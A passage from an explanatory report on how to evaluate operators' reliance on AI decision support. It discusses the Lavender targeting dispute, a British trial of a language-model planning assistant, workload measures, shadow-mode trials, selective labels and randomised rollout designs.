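*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a documented reason for agreeing with the AI as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. If only overrides need a written reason, accepting becomes easier and the override rate will probably fall. A ship's crew facing a missile doesn't have time to write down a reason, so evaluators may have to collect reasons afterwards. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) adds that a high correction rate does not in itself show good oversight, and that evaluators should review individual cases too.

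### The dispute over Lavender

The most disputed claims about people approving AI recommendations concern Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza to search data on suspected combatants and recommend targets. *Black Box Warfare* cites reports that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign, and that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. A reader quotes this passage in the comments below Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, and asks how it fits with the paper's finding of algorithm aversion.

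Kahn and colleagues write that the initial reporting, which said operators had only seconds to decide, was "likely incorrect", and they cite later reporting by the Washington Post. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had agreed to accept. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE states that in the Israeli military, only a commander can make the final decision to use force.

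These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A commander can hold the final decision and still make it in 20 seconds. A short approval may be the last step after other people have spent hours on the target, or it may be the only check. If commanders decide in advance that a certain confidence score is enough, they also accept a certain number of errors. An operator who then approves nearly everything above that score is following that policy, so a low override rate would not be evidence of automation bias.

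We also can't tell from the number of targets how long officers spent on each one. Forty officers working eight hours a day could spend 20 minutes on each of 37,000 targets in less than six weeks. At 20 seconds each, they would need about 206 working hours between them and could finish in less than a day. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found aversion in an experiment, but people may behave differently during months of war, so officers in Gaza may still have approved targets hastily.

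None of these accounts gives an override rate, and the rate alone would not resolve the dispute. Investigators would need to know the full range of review times, which evidence operators opened, what checks they made before and after each approval, and what rules they were following. They would also need an independent assessment of a random sample of approved and rejected targets to find out how many of each the operators got right.

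## How is a study of operators at work designed?

To find out what operators neglect while reading the AI's advice, evaluators have to watch them do a whole task, with several events competing for their attention. An override log doesn't record this. The evaluators record what the operators look at, what they do and how hard the work feels. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) describes such a study, done for the simulation company CAE and the British Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. It tested a planning assistant built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. When the task was busy, people investigated fewer threats with the assistant than without it.

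### A British trial of a planning assistant

Participants guarded a simulated industrial site beside a waterway, using a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed response unit and an emergency vehicle. Intruders, attacks, false alarms and environmental hazards appeared at set times. Participants had to send a unit to investigate each one, then send whatever was needed to resolve it. For example, if the drone showed that a suspicious person near the fence was a lost civilian, they had to send a guard to help.

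The assistant combined three OpenAI models. o1 wrote an overall plan before each run, o1-mini followed the simulation's event log and suggested the next step within about 10 seconds, and GPT-4o answered typed questions. Participants could ignore all of this help.

Ten CAE employees took part, none of whom had military experience. Each did four runs of about ten minutes. Two runs were low-demand, with five threats that came one after another, and two were high-demand, with 14 threats that could overlap. At each level of demand, participants had the assistant in one run and not in the other. The assistant's window stayed on the screen in the unaided runs but showed nothing new. The simulation logged every action, an eye tracker recorded where participants looked, and participants filled in questionnaires after each run.

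| | Low demand, no AI | Low demand, AI | High demand, no AI | High demand, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80.0% | 76.0% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Average time to investigate | 41 s | 48 s | 73 s | 73 s |
| Average time from investigation to resolution | 69 s | 90 s | 64 s | 51 s |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 38.6 | 50.9 | 65.9 | 70.7 |

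In the high-demand runs, people investigated about 9.4 of the 14 threats with the assistant and 11.7 without it. They resolved nearly six either way, and the differences in response time were not statistically significant.

The two identical investigation times under high demand are less reassuring than they look because they cover only investigated threats, about 12 per run without the assistant and about 9 with it.

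### Distraction, and another possible explanation

Price and colleagues think the assistant distracted people from the tactical situation. It took up about a fifth of their viewing time, and the time they spent looking at the map and the event messages fell by about a quarter. The advice came as dense text in a rough interface, so people had to read whole sentences while new threats appeared. People seldom questioned the assistant, and on average they gave about four yes-or-no replies and asked one question of their own per run.

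The research team judged most of the suggestions credible but did not formally score their accuracy, and some were plainly wrong. The assistant placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, where there was water, and told a participant that more armed units were available when there was only one. It also had no information on where the units were, so it couldn't recommend the nearest. It could, however, reveal future threats to anyone who asked, because the planning model had access to the scenario files. That flaw could have given the aided runs an unfair advantage, yet performance did not improve.

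Another possible explanation for the same results is that the assistant's suggestions led people to finish dealing with known threats instead of sending a unit to look at new ones. Under high demand, people with the assistant resolved about 62 per cent of the threats they investigated, compared with 50 per cent without it. With only five units to share, concentrating on known threats would reduce the number investigated even if nobody was distracted. Whether that was a bad choice would depend on what the neglected threats turned out to be.

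The instructions may also have contributed. The researchers encouraged participants to use the assistant and asked them to help identify its limitations, so participants may have spent some of their reading time on exploration that an operator on duty wouldn't do.

### Linking each record to the same event

Evaluators could separate these explanations by synchronizing the simulation log with the eye tracker and examining each threat as a separate case. Suppose an intruder appears at 6:10 into a run, while the participant is reading the assistant's text. If the participant doesn't look at the map until 6:30, the delay fits distraction. If the participant sees the intruder at 6:12 but keeps the drone on an earlier threat, as the assistant advised, the slow response is due to a choice of priorities.

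An interviewer can replay a logged moment and ask what the participant was thinking. Without the replay, participants have to reconstruct their reasons from memory and may give a tidier account than the log supports. The interview is needed too, because researchers can only guess at those reasons from the log. An eye tracker records where participants looked, but they can look at an icon without taking in what it means.

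Questionnaire ratings also need to be linked to the log. Participants' trust in the assistant fell from 70 out of 100 under low demand to 52.5 under high demand, but they gave only one rating per run, so it isn't clear whether they had noticed bad advice or just lacked the time to read good advice. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Short, Cady and colleagues, reports that a US Army laboratory collected both qualitative and quantitative measures of trust from more than 80 soldiers in table-top, simulated and force-on-force events. Measures like these are more useful to a designer when each rating refers to a particular recommendation and the log shows whether that recommendation was right.

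### Checking the statistics

The most reliable figures in the British study come from its paired tests. A paired test takes the difference between each person's scores in the two conditions, then compares the average difference with how much the differences vary. For threats investigated under high demand, the average difference was 16.5 percentage points, or 4.44 times its standard error (the typical error in such an average). The *p* value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect, was 0.006 after the researchers multiplied it by four because they had made four comparisons. The printed figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 to 25 points, or roughly one to three and a half threats per run.

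The study also reports an analysis of variance, which tests the effects of the assistant and of demand together. Its main statistic, *F*, compares the variation between conditions with random variation, and a large *F* should come with a small *p*. Several of the printed *F* and *p* values don't match. For time spent looking at the event messages, the paper gives *F* = 0.37 and *p* = 0.001, but an *F* that small would give a *p* of about 0.55. For ratings of time pressure, it gives the same *F* for the effect of the assistant and the effect of demand, but different *p* values. These *F* values most likely belong to the test of whether the two effects interact, and were printed beside the wrong *p* values.

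The degrees of freedom are wrong too. They reflect how much independent information is left for estimating random variation. The paper gives 36, which would be right for 40 different people divided into four groups. The correct number for ten people who each do all four runs is 9.

Two of the paired results comparing low with high demand also seem to be in each other's rows. None of these errors affects the paired result for the assistant under high demand, which agrees with the averages and spreads printed beside it.

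### What ten people can and can't show

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. For a paired test at the conventional 5 per cent threshold, the number of people they need is approximately

*n* = 7.85 ÷ *d*² + 2,

where *d* is the true average difference divided by the standard deviation of people's individual differences. Ten people are enough only if *d* is about 1. An effect half that size needs 34 people, and one of 0.2 needs about 200.

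In the British study, the individual differences in threats investigated had a standard deviation of about 12 points, so the study could reliably detect a change of about 12 points. Allowing for four comparisons raises the detectable change to about 15 points. The observed fall of 16.5 points was just above that. In a study this small, only a large observed effect can pass the significance test, so the true fall may well be smaller.

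For the same reason, "no significant change" is weak evidence of no change. If people's results with and without the assistant were unrelated, the margin of error for threats resolved under high demand would be about 14 points either way, or two threats per run. The assistant could have helped or hurt by that much without the study detecting it. People also resolved threats about 13 seconds faster with the assistant under high demand, but ten people are too few to show whether that was a real gain or chance.

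Price and colleagues list other limits. Their participants were new to the task, the simulation and the assistant, so they had more to learn in the aided runs. They may not have needed advice, because the task was simple and most threats could be handled by sending a suitable unit and leaving it there. OpenAI has since released much stronger models. The study is therefore good evidence that an assistant can take up users' attention, but weak evidence of how trained operators would perform with a current model and a better display.

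### Measuring workload

The workload scores came from the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s. People rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. The performance scale runs from perfect to failure, so a high rating means people think they did badly.

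*Investigating the Task Load* (2025) describes the full procedure. Each person sees all 15 possible pairs of the six scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the load. The number of times the person picks a scale becomes its weight, and the overall score is

workload = (sum of each rating × its weight) ÷ 15,

with ratings from 0 to 100. The weights let people differ in what makes a task hard for them. Suppose an operator gives these answers:

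| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Own performance | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Effort | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted score is 960 ÷ 15 = 64, while the simple average of the six ratings is 50. Many researchers skip the weights to save time, and some have found that the two scores are usually correlated. Either is acceptable if evaluators use the same one throughout, but a weighted score from one trial is hard to compare with an unweighted score from another. As a shortcut, Price and colleagues had participants rank the six scales.

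The assistant appeared to raise workload by about 12 points under low demand and 5 under high demand, but the overall effect was not statistically significant. The apparent increase is still concerning because reducing workload is one of the main reasons to give operators an assistant.

A questionnaire at the end of a run gives one score for the whole run. People may mainly remember the worst moment or the last one, and a crew that has just lost a ship may rate the work as harder than a luckier crew that did the same work.

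Physiological measures can show when an operator's mental load rose. Pupils tend to widen with more mental effort, and the time between heartbeats usually varies less. Sensors can record both continuously without interrupting the operator. But pupils also react to the brightness of the screen, and the heart reacts to fear and movement. Evaluators should therefore compare each operator's readings with that operator's resting level, and check whether a jump coincides with a new threat or a change of display.

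Secondary tasks measure an operator's spare capacity. For example, the operator answers routine radio calls while doing the main job, and the evaluators time the answers. If two crews identify aircraft equally well, but one takes 2 seconds to answer and the other takes 5, the slower crew probably has less attention to spare for a surprise. The extra task has to be light and realistic, or it will overload the operator.

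In an early experiment of this kind, *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had eighteen people make targeting decisions in a simulation while also doing a secondary task. Participants had several forms of automated help at two levels of reliability. They were faster with reliable help than when working manually. When the more reliable automation was wrong, accuracy suffered more if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. With the less reliable automation, both kinds of help did harm when they were wrong. The researchers advised designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations to let users inspect the raw data.

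### Testing the same people twice

In a within-person design, like the British one, everyone works both with and without the AI, so the study needs fewer people. If scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.5, a study with separate groups needs four times as many participants for the same precision.

To keep practice and fatigue from favouring one condition, evaluators can use a crossover, in which half the participants start with the tool and half without, then swap. With four conditions, researchers can use a Latin square, a set of orders in which each condition comes once in each position:

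| | First run | Second run | Third run | Fourth run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Low | High | High + AI | Low + AI |
| Order 2 | High | Low + AI | Low | High + AI |
| Order 3 | Low + AI | High + AI | High | Low |
| Order 4 | High + AI | Low | Low + AI | High |

In this particular square, each condition also comes immediately after each of the others exactly once. Price and colleagues also used a Latin square, but ten people can't be divided evenly among four orders, so some orders must have had more people than others. Eight or twelve participants would have avoided that.

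A balanced order can't remove carry-over, which happens when using the tool changes how people later work without it. Suppose people score 60 unaided, practice adds 5 points to whichever run comes second, and the AI adds 10. Suppose they also learn from the AI's suggestions and keep 6 of those 10 points after it is gone. Those who start unaided score 60 and then 75, so the AI appears to raise their score by 15. Those who start with the AI score 70 and then 71, so it appears to lower their score by 1. The average apparent gain is 7, although the AI added 10.

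Comparing only everyone's first run gives the right answer here (70 against 60), but loses the precision of the crossover. Long breaks and new scenarios reduce carry-over. Evaluators should also train people until their scores level off, and rotate the scenarios between conditions so that the AI condition doesn't always get the easier one. In advice tasks, they must also decide whether to ask for an answer before showing the advice, as Kahn and colleagues did at West Point.

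### Separate groups: German soldiers and a news archive

Using separate groups, one with the tool and one without, prevents experience in one condition from affecting results in the other. This design is the natural choice when training with the tool would permanently change how a crew works. When people work in crews, the evaluators should count crews rather than individuals in the sample, because crewmates' results are related.

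In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned German soldiers on an intelligence master's course to work with an AI tool (14 people) or without it (15). Both groups had 30 minutes and the same 50 news articles, some in Arabic, Persian, Russian or French. They had to brief a commander on the 2017 sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in Syria by answering factual and analytical questions, then judging how likely various claims were.

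Both groups used the same interface, and their conditions differed in little except the AI. The AI group could type whole questions, read automatic summaries, and see names and places highlighted. The control group used keyword search and saw the first words of each paragraph instead of summaries.

Seven experienced analysts supplied the reference answers. On average, the AI group scored 18.2 points and the control group 11.5 (*p* = 0.007). The plausible gain is about 2 to 11.5 points, so the AI very probably helped, but by an uncertain amount. The AI group's likelihood estimates were also closer to the experts', though its members were no more confident in their estimates than the control group.

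Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the AI helped mainly with direct, factual questions, but their evidence for that is weaker. On a set of factual questions, the AI group averaged 3.6 points against the other group's 2.5, a statistically significant gain of 45 per cent. On a set of more complex questions, it averaged 1.7 against 1.0, a gain of 71 per cent that was not significant. Scores on the complex set varied more from person to person, which makes any gain harder to detect. Both groups also ran short of time towards the end, where some of the complex questions were. A direct test would shuffle the questions and check whether the gain differs between the two kinds.

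The tool's one clear weakness was trick questions. When the researchers asked which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed, the AI search gave a wrong answer instead of "none". It also failed a similar question, because it always found a passage that seemed relevant. Military evaluators could also include questions that the data can't answer.

The experiment didn't measure speed or workload separately, since the AI and control groups both had 30 minutes. The researchers base their suggestion that AI could save time on a comparison with the experts, who took 3 hours 49 minutes on average. The experiment also had no AI-alone score, although the researchers could have obtained one by giving the software the questions and marking its answers in the same way.

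### Serving personnel and newer models

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, recorded behaviour in a larger within-person experiment. In 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy each watched 12 short clips through the sight of a simulated remote weapon and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips had correct labels like those image-recognition software produces, some had incorrect labels and some had none.

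The labels had no significant effect on whether the trainees decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on what they saw themselves, and that being told the labels could be wrong may have made them sceptical. The test may also have been too easy to show an effect. The results imply that trainees were right about 95 per cent of the time in one set of clips, so labels could improve little. Even for the harder set at the higher video resolution, the margin of error is wide enough that correct labels could have raised the odds of a right decision by as much as half, relative to the average clip. Evaluators can avoid using cases that are too easy by piloting them first and keeping those that people get right about 60 to 80 per cent of the time.

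A reader commenting on Schneier's post about the Israeli targeting experiments wondered whether personnel behave differently when they know researchers are studying them. That could affect any of these studies, but it distorts the comparison most when people can guess what the researchers hope to find. The briefing should therefore present the AI neutrally and tell people they are free to ignore it.

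There still seems to be no published experiment that measures how serving operators perform a realistic task with and without a current language model. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, an experimental tool tried at Fort Irwin that is meant to cut planning from hours or days to seconds. A Small Wars Journal account of a trial at the U.S. Army's Command and General Staff College concludes that language models speed up text-heavy analysis but that people must check the output for realism. *From Hype to Reality*, by Lynch and Niss, follows one airman's use of language models for three months. A case study of one person can't establish an average effect, but unlike a 90-minute session, it can show how trust changes over weeks.

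*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch, 2026) describes an ongoing study with four image analysts of the Brazilian Air Force. The AI assistant runs on a laptop with no internet connection to keep classified material secure. It uses small models from 2024 and early 2025 and searches a manual on identifying radars and other electronic equipment. So far, the researchers have tested the analysts and the software separately.

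On a ten-question test about the manual, three analysts scored 10 and the fourth scored 8. The best software setup also scored 8, which the paper's summary describes as matching the human score, but it matched only the lowest. The software took 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer, while the analysts took 26.5 minutes on average. When it also had to justify its answers, which the researchers consider essential for checking them, it took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst.

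The analysts also wrote a reconnaissance report by hand and gave the workload an unweighted score of 4.2 on a scale of 1 to 7. They rated mental demand highest, at 6.0. The same four analysts are due to repeat the task with the assistant, so practice could explain any improvement.

The researchers could fix this by giving each analyst six new images, three with the assistant and three without, in a different mixed order for each person. Colleagues could then score all 24 reports without knowing which ones had AI help. Four analysts would be too few to represent a large profession, but Dantas and colleagues say very few people are trained for this work, so four may be a useful share of everyone who would ever use the tool.

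## What can a shadow-mode trial show before anyone relies on the AI?

Simulations and written tests leave out much of what makes real work difficult, such as late data, broken feeds and long quiet periods. Running the AI in shadow mode lets evaluators test it under these conditions without asking anyone to trust it. The AI receives the same live inputs as the staff, and the evaluators record its output but hide it from the people making the decisions. In medicine this is often called a silent trial.

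### Running the trial

Suppose a headquarters wants to test software that spots missile launchers in drone video. The trial would have five steps:

1. The evaluators freeze the software, fixing the model version, its settings and the score at which it raises an alert.
2. They connect it to the live video that the staff watch, with the same delays and gaps.
3. They timestamp every output and store it where neither the staff nor the developers can read or alter it.
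4. The staff work as usual, and the evaluators log what they decide and when.
5. Judges score both sets of decisions without knowing which came from the software.

The Department of Defense warns that rapid changes to AI systems make it hard to generalise from any one test. If a supplier replaces the model halfway through a trial, the average score combines results from both versions and doesn't measure the performance of either.

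Software may write full sentences where an officer writes three abbreviations, so someone has to put both into the same template to hide the source from the judges. The judges should see only the information that had arrived by the time of the decision. Afterwards, evaluators can ask them to guess which entries came from the software. If there were equal numbers of each and the judges guess right much more than half the time, the scoring wasn't really blind.

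The evaluators also have to decide in advance what to do if the software spots a launcher that the staff have missed. A monitor with permission to warn the staff could protect a threatened unit. But the warning would change what the staff did next, so the evaluators should score that case only up to the moment of the warning.

### Emergency calls in Copenhagen

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that analyzes emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to possible cardiac arrests. For 16 months, a computer randomly showed or hid each eligible alert. The calls with hidden alerts amount to a silent trial, and comparing them with the other calls shows what changed when dispatchers saw the output.

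The software processed 169,049 calls, including 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests that ambulance crews had not witnessed:

| | Dispatchers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Other calls correctly ruled out | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

The software raised its hidden alerts an average of 22 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest. But it was down so often that it did not process a quarter of all calls. Blomberg and colleagues found that this downtime affected arrests and other calls equally. If unprocessed calls count as misses, the software would have caught only about 63 per cent of arrests (0.747 × 0.85), fewer than the dispatchers did.

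Seeing the alerts made little difference. After exclusions, such as calls in which someone had already started resuscitation, dispatchers recognised 304 of 336 arrests (90.5 per cent) with the alert hidden and 296 of 318 (93.1 per cent) with it visible. The difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 7. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes either way.

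The hidden alerts also show the most that dispatchers could have gained from the software. They missed 32 of the 336 arrests that it had flagged, so following every alert would have raised recognition of these arrests by 9.5 points. A silent trial can measure this maximum gain, but not how much of it people will achieve once they see the alerts.

Dispatchers had some reason for caution, since more than four in five alerts were false. Even so, Blomberg and colleagues calculate that obeying every alert in both groups would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests but required 1,519 more emergency ambulance responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest caught.

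### What changes when people see the advice

Whether people use good advice can depend on how managers introduce it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult at a chain of clinics in Nairobi, where the language-model tool checks clinicians' notes for mistakes. About half the clinicians saw its warnings, and for the rest it ran in shadow mode. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and helped with the analysis.

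At first, 35 to 40 per cent of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, the most serious kind. Engineers then made the software faster, while managers coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The rate fell to 20 per cent among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40 per cent among those who didn't. No one could have predicted either the poor start or the later improvement from a silent trial alone.

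The clinicians who saw the alerts also seem to have learned what triggered them. The share of their visits in which the software's first response was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent, so the tool was checking different notes by the end. A military tool's inputs could change in a similar way if the enemy noticed which decoys fooled it. A shadow-mode trial can't show this effect because nobody acts on the tool's output, so the enemy can't see which decoys fool it.

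Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later ran a randomised trial of the same tool, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They found better notes and treatment plans but no significant change in how often treatment failed. Experts who reviewed the advice behind 1,000 red alerts judged about 92 per cent of it mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5 per cent.

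### Cases that nobody checked

The Copenhagen researchers could check their results against a national registry that recorded cardiac arrests whether or not the dispatcher had recognised them. Military staff seldom have such a record. They send a drone to look at objects that seem suspicious, and may never learn what the other objects were.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains it with loans. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it can't check whether software would have been right to approve someone the loan officer refused.

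In an invented week of drone surveillance, a crew sees 1,000 objects and investigates 100 of them. The AI, in shadow mode, flags 120.

| | Launchers | Other objects | Never checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew and AI both flagged | 55 | 15 | 0 |
| Only the crew flagged | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Only the AI flagged | ? | ? | 50 |
| Neither flagged | ? | ? | 850 |

Among the checked objects, the crew found all 60 launchers and the AI found 55. The crew was certain to get a perfect score because any launcher it ignored was not counted, so the AI could only match the crew or do worse. The two also agreed about 920 of the 1,000 objects. Presenting this 92 per cent as the AI's accuracy would be misleading, because software that copied all the crew's mistakes would score 100 per cent.

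The evaluators can score the 30 objects that only the crew flagged. The AI would have missed 5 launchers there and avoided 25 wasted investigations. The 850 objects that neither flagged don't affect the difference between them, since both made the same choice. The uncertainty about that difference therefore comes entirely from the 50 objects that only the AI flagged. If misses and false alarms count equally, a formula that D'Amour draws from work by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the width of the possible range:

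2 × share of objects that only the AI flagged = 2 × 5% = 10 percentage points.

The AI is 3 points less accurate than the crew if none of the 50 is a launcher, and 7 points more accurate if all of them are.

### Filling in the missing answers

The most reliable remedy is to investigate a random sample. Say the crew checks 20 of the 50 objects that only the AI flagged and finds 8 launchers. That suggests about 20 launchers among the 50, with a plausible range of 12 to 29. On this estimate, the AI found 75 of 80 launchers (94 per cent) and the crew found 60 (75 per cent), which reverses the original ranking. The AI also raised about 45 false alarms, compared with the crew's 40.

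The crew and the AI may both have missed other launchers among the 850 objects that neither flagged. Finding out takes a large sample. If the crew checks 50 of these objects and finds no launchers, the rest could still include nearly 50. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* concludes that statistical corrections don't work well when a study has few known misses, so they are a poor substitute for checking. In wartime, sending drones to look at random objects takes them away from other work, so evaluators may have to do most of this checking in exercises.

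Later events show what some objects were without any extra flights. If an object that the crew ignored on Monday fires a missile on Thursday, evaluators can check whether the AI had flagged it. Launchers that fire may be easier to spot than those that stay hidden, though, so evaluators should report these cases separately from the random sample.

Experts can also judge cases from recordings, but they may disagree. Korom and colleagues had 108 doctors score 5,666 visits without knowing whether the clinicians had seen the AI's warnings. Two doctors scored each of 1,387 visits independently, and the researchers measured their agreement with a statistic called kappa:

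κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The doctors' kappa was 0.23 on whether the diagnosis contained an error. They found such errors in about a third of visits, so this kappa implies that two doctors agreed about 66 per cent of the time, compared with the 56 per cent expected by chance.

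If the judges don't know the source, random disagreement among them tends to hide a real difference rather than create a false one. Despite the disagreement, the Nairobi sample was large enough to show that clinicians who had the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors.

Korom and colleagues also used AI judges. Ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed 21.5 per cent fewer treatment errors with the tool than without it, while the doctors' ratings showed 12.7 per cent fewer. The tool also ran on an OpenAI model, so GPT-4.1's ratings may have been biased towards notes that followed a related model's advice.

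De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose another method, using experts' consistent judgements to fill in missing outcomes. This could save work on easy cases. But if every officer overlooks the same kind of camouflage, the filled-in answers will repeat the mistake.

### Live feeds and recorded missions

Evaluators can also replay recorded missions to test several versions of the software on identical inputs, and they can choose missions with rare events. In Copenhagen, an earlier study of past calls found that the software detected 84.1 per cent of cardiac arrests, very close to its later live result.

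Tests on old data predicted performance on new patients much less well in Toronto. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested software there that looks for obstructions in ultrasound images of infants' kidneys. The software's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen obstructed kidney as higher risk than an unobstructed one, so guessing would score 0.50. It scored 0.90 on old images but 0.50 in a silent trial on new patients, where it labelled every kidney as obstructed.

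The new patients were younger, and more of their obstructions were on the right side, but adjusting for both raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was that the old images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the score to about 0.85. The researchers then retrained the software, and it scored above 0.90 in a second silent trial on other patients. A military system could fail in the same way if a drone's video started passing through different compression software.

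Even the final Toronto score partly measures agreement with the staff. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery for it, so the reference answer depended on the surgeons' decisions.

A replay should release each piece of data at the time it originally arrived. Archives may contain later corrections, such as an "unknown" aircraft relabelled as friendly, and these would give the software the answer in advance.

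Replay also can't show the consequences of a different choice. Suppose the original crew turned the drone's camera north to follow a truck, and the AI would have turned it south. Nobody can score what the AI would have found, because the recording contains no video of the south. If the AI recommends firing at the truck, the truck in the recording keeps driving, so the replay can't show what the shot would have done.

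In a replay, events don't respond to anyone's choices, even those of a crew using the AI. In live shadowing, events respond to what the staff do but not to what the AI would have done. Either method works well for labelling objects, since a label by itself doesn't change the video. For a sequence of choices, evaluators should stop scoring when the AI first departs from what the staff did, or use a simulator.

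*AI as an intervention* recommends combining silent trials with off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate what would have happened under different decisions. This method needs examples of staff making the AI's preferred choice in similar situations. If the AI would have turned a camera south but no crew ever did in a similar situation, the records contain little evidence of what the camera would have found.

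### Military examples

Public examples of military shadow-mode trials are hard to find. Neither the Air Force's sprints nor the Brazilian study qualifies, because operators used the tools in the sprints and the study compared analysts with software on a written test. Armed forces may have run shadow trials and kept the results secret. Medicine has more experience with them, but *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that the methods vary and have no common standard.

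Finding the true answers would probably be the hardest part of a military trial. According to *AI for Military Decision Making*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, commanders struggle to get accurate data on both friendly and enemy forces.

Aircraft identification would be a good place to start. Evaluators can later use flight records to identify friendly jets and many airliners, whether or not the ship's crew paid attention to them. In a shadow trial, they could therefore count how often the software and the crew each labelled a friendly aircraft hostile, even if many enemy aircraft were never identified. If the software made no such error on 3,000 friendly aircraft, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000.

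## How can AI be introduced so that its effect can be estimated?

Once a shadow-mode trial has shown how well the software works on live data, the next step is a controlled rollout, in which some cases, shifts or units get the AI before others. The order should be random. If commanders choose it, they may put their best units first, and nobody will be able to separate the AI's effect from the units' skill.

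### Four ways to share out a tool

| Assigned at random | What the comparison estimates | Main threat | Suitable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Effect of seeing the advice on one decision | Habits spread to cases without advice | Maintenance triage |
| Shifts | Effect of having the tool for a whole shift | Work and ideas pass to the next shift | Intelligence reporting |
| Units | Effect of equipping and training a unit | Too few units | Planning staff work |
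| Starting dates | Effect of the tool as it spreads | Other changes over time | Planning or supply tools that arrive in batches |

In maintenance triage, technicians decide which aircraft parts to replace now and which to leave. They make many such decisions, and a computer can show the AI's advice for a random half of them. Each technician works both with and without advice, so differences in skill between technicians largely cancel out.

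Intelligence analysts share sources and drafts, so evaluators can't easily hide the AI for one report and show it for the next. Instead, they can pair similar shifts and toss a coin to decide which shift in each pair gets the AI. Some analysts working without the AI will still finish reports that an earlier shift began with it. Switching the AI on or off weekly reduces this problem but leaves fewer periods to compare.

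A whole staff produces a plan over several days, so either the whole staff should have the tool or none of it should. The estimate then includes the effect of the training and new procedures that come with the tool, which is useful because new technology seldom works without them. Miller (2025), in *Then What?*, cites a review of 17 technologies that transformed military operations, all of which needed changes in areas such as doctrine, organisation and training. With only a few staffs, the group with the tool may be better or worse than the other by chance. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) suggests using pretest scores to balance the two groups.

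In a stepped wedge, every unit eventually gets the tool, and chance decides the order. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, recommend it when a force can't supply everyone at once. Suppose that three brigades start at a score of 60, practice adds 4 points each quarter and the tool adds 5. Bold scores are those with the tool:

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
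|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brigade A | 60 | **69** | **73** | **77** |
| Brigade B | 60 | 64 | **73** | **77** |
| Brigade C | 60 | 64 | 68 | **77** |

Comparing brigades within quarters 2 and 3 gives the correct gain of 5 points. Comparing the overall averages, 74.3 with the tool and 62.7 without it, gives a gain of almost 12 points, which is too high because most of the scores with the tool come from later quarters, when everyone had more practice. Researchers don't always account for changes over time. *Analysis and reporting of stepped wedge randomised controlled trials* found ten completed analyses published between 2010 and 2014. Only six of them reported the trend over time, and one made no allowance for it.

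### Comparing people, AI and both in one trial

Maintenance triage has the same selective labels problem as drone surveillance. If technicians replace a part, nobody learns whether it would have failed. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that evaluators can still measure whether AI reduces errors, provided that chance decides when people see its recommendation. Here are invented results for two random groups of 1,000 parts:

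| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Left in place and failed | 40 | 28 |
| Left in place and lasted | 760 | 762 |
| Replaced | 200 | 210 |

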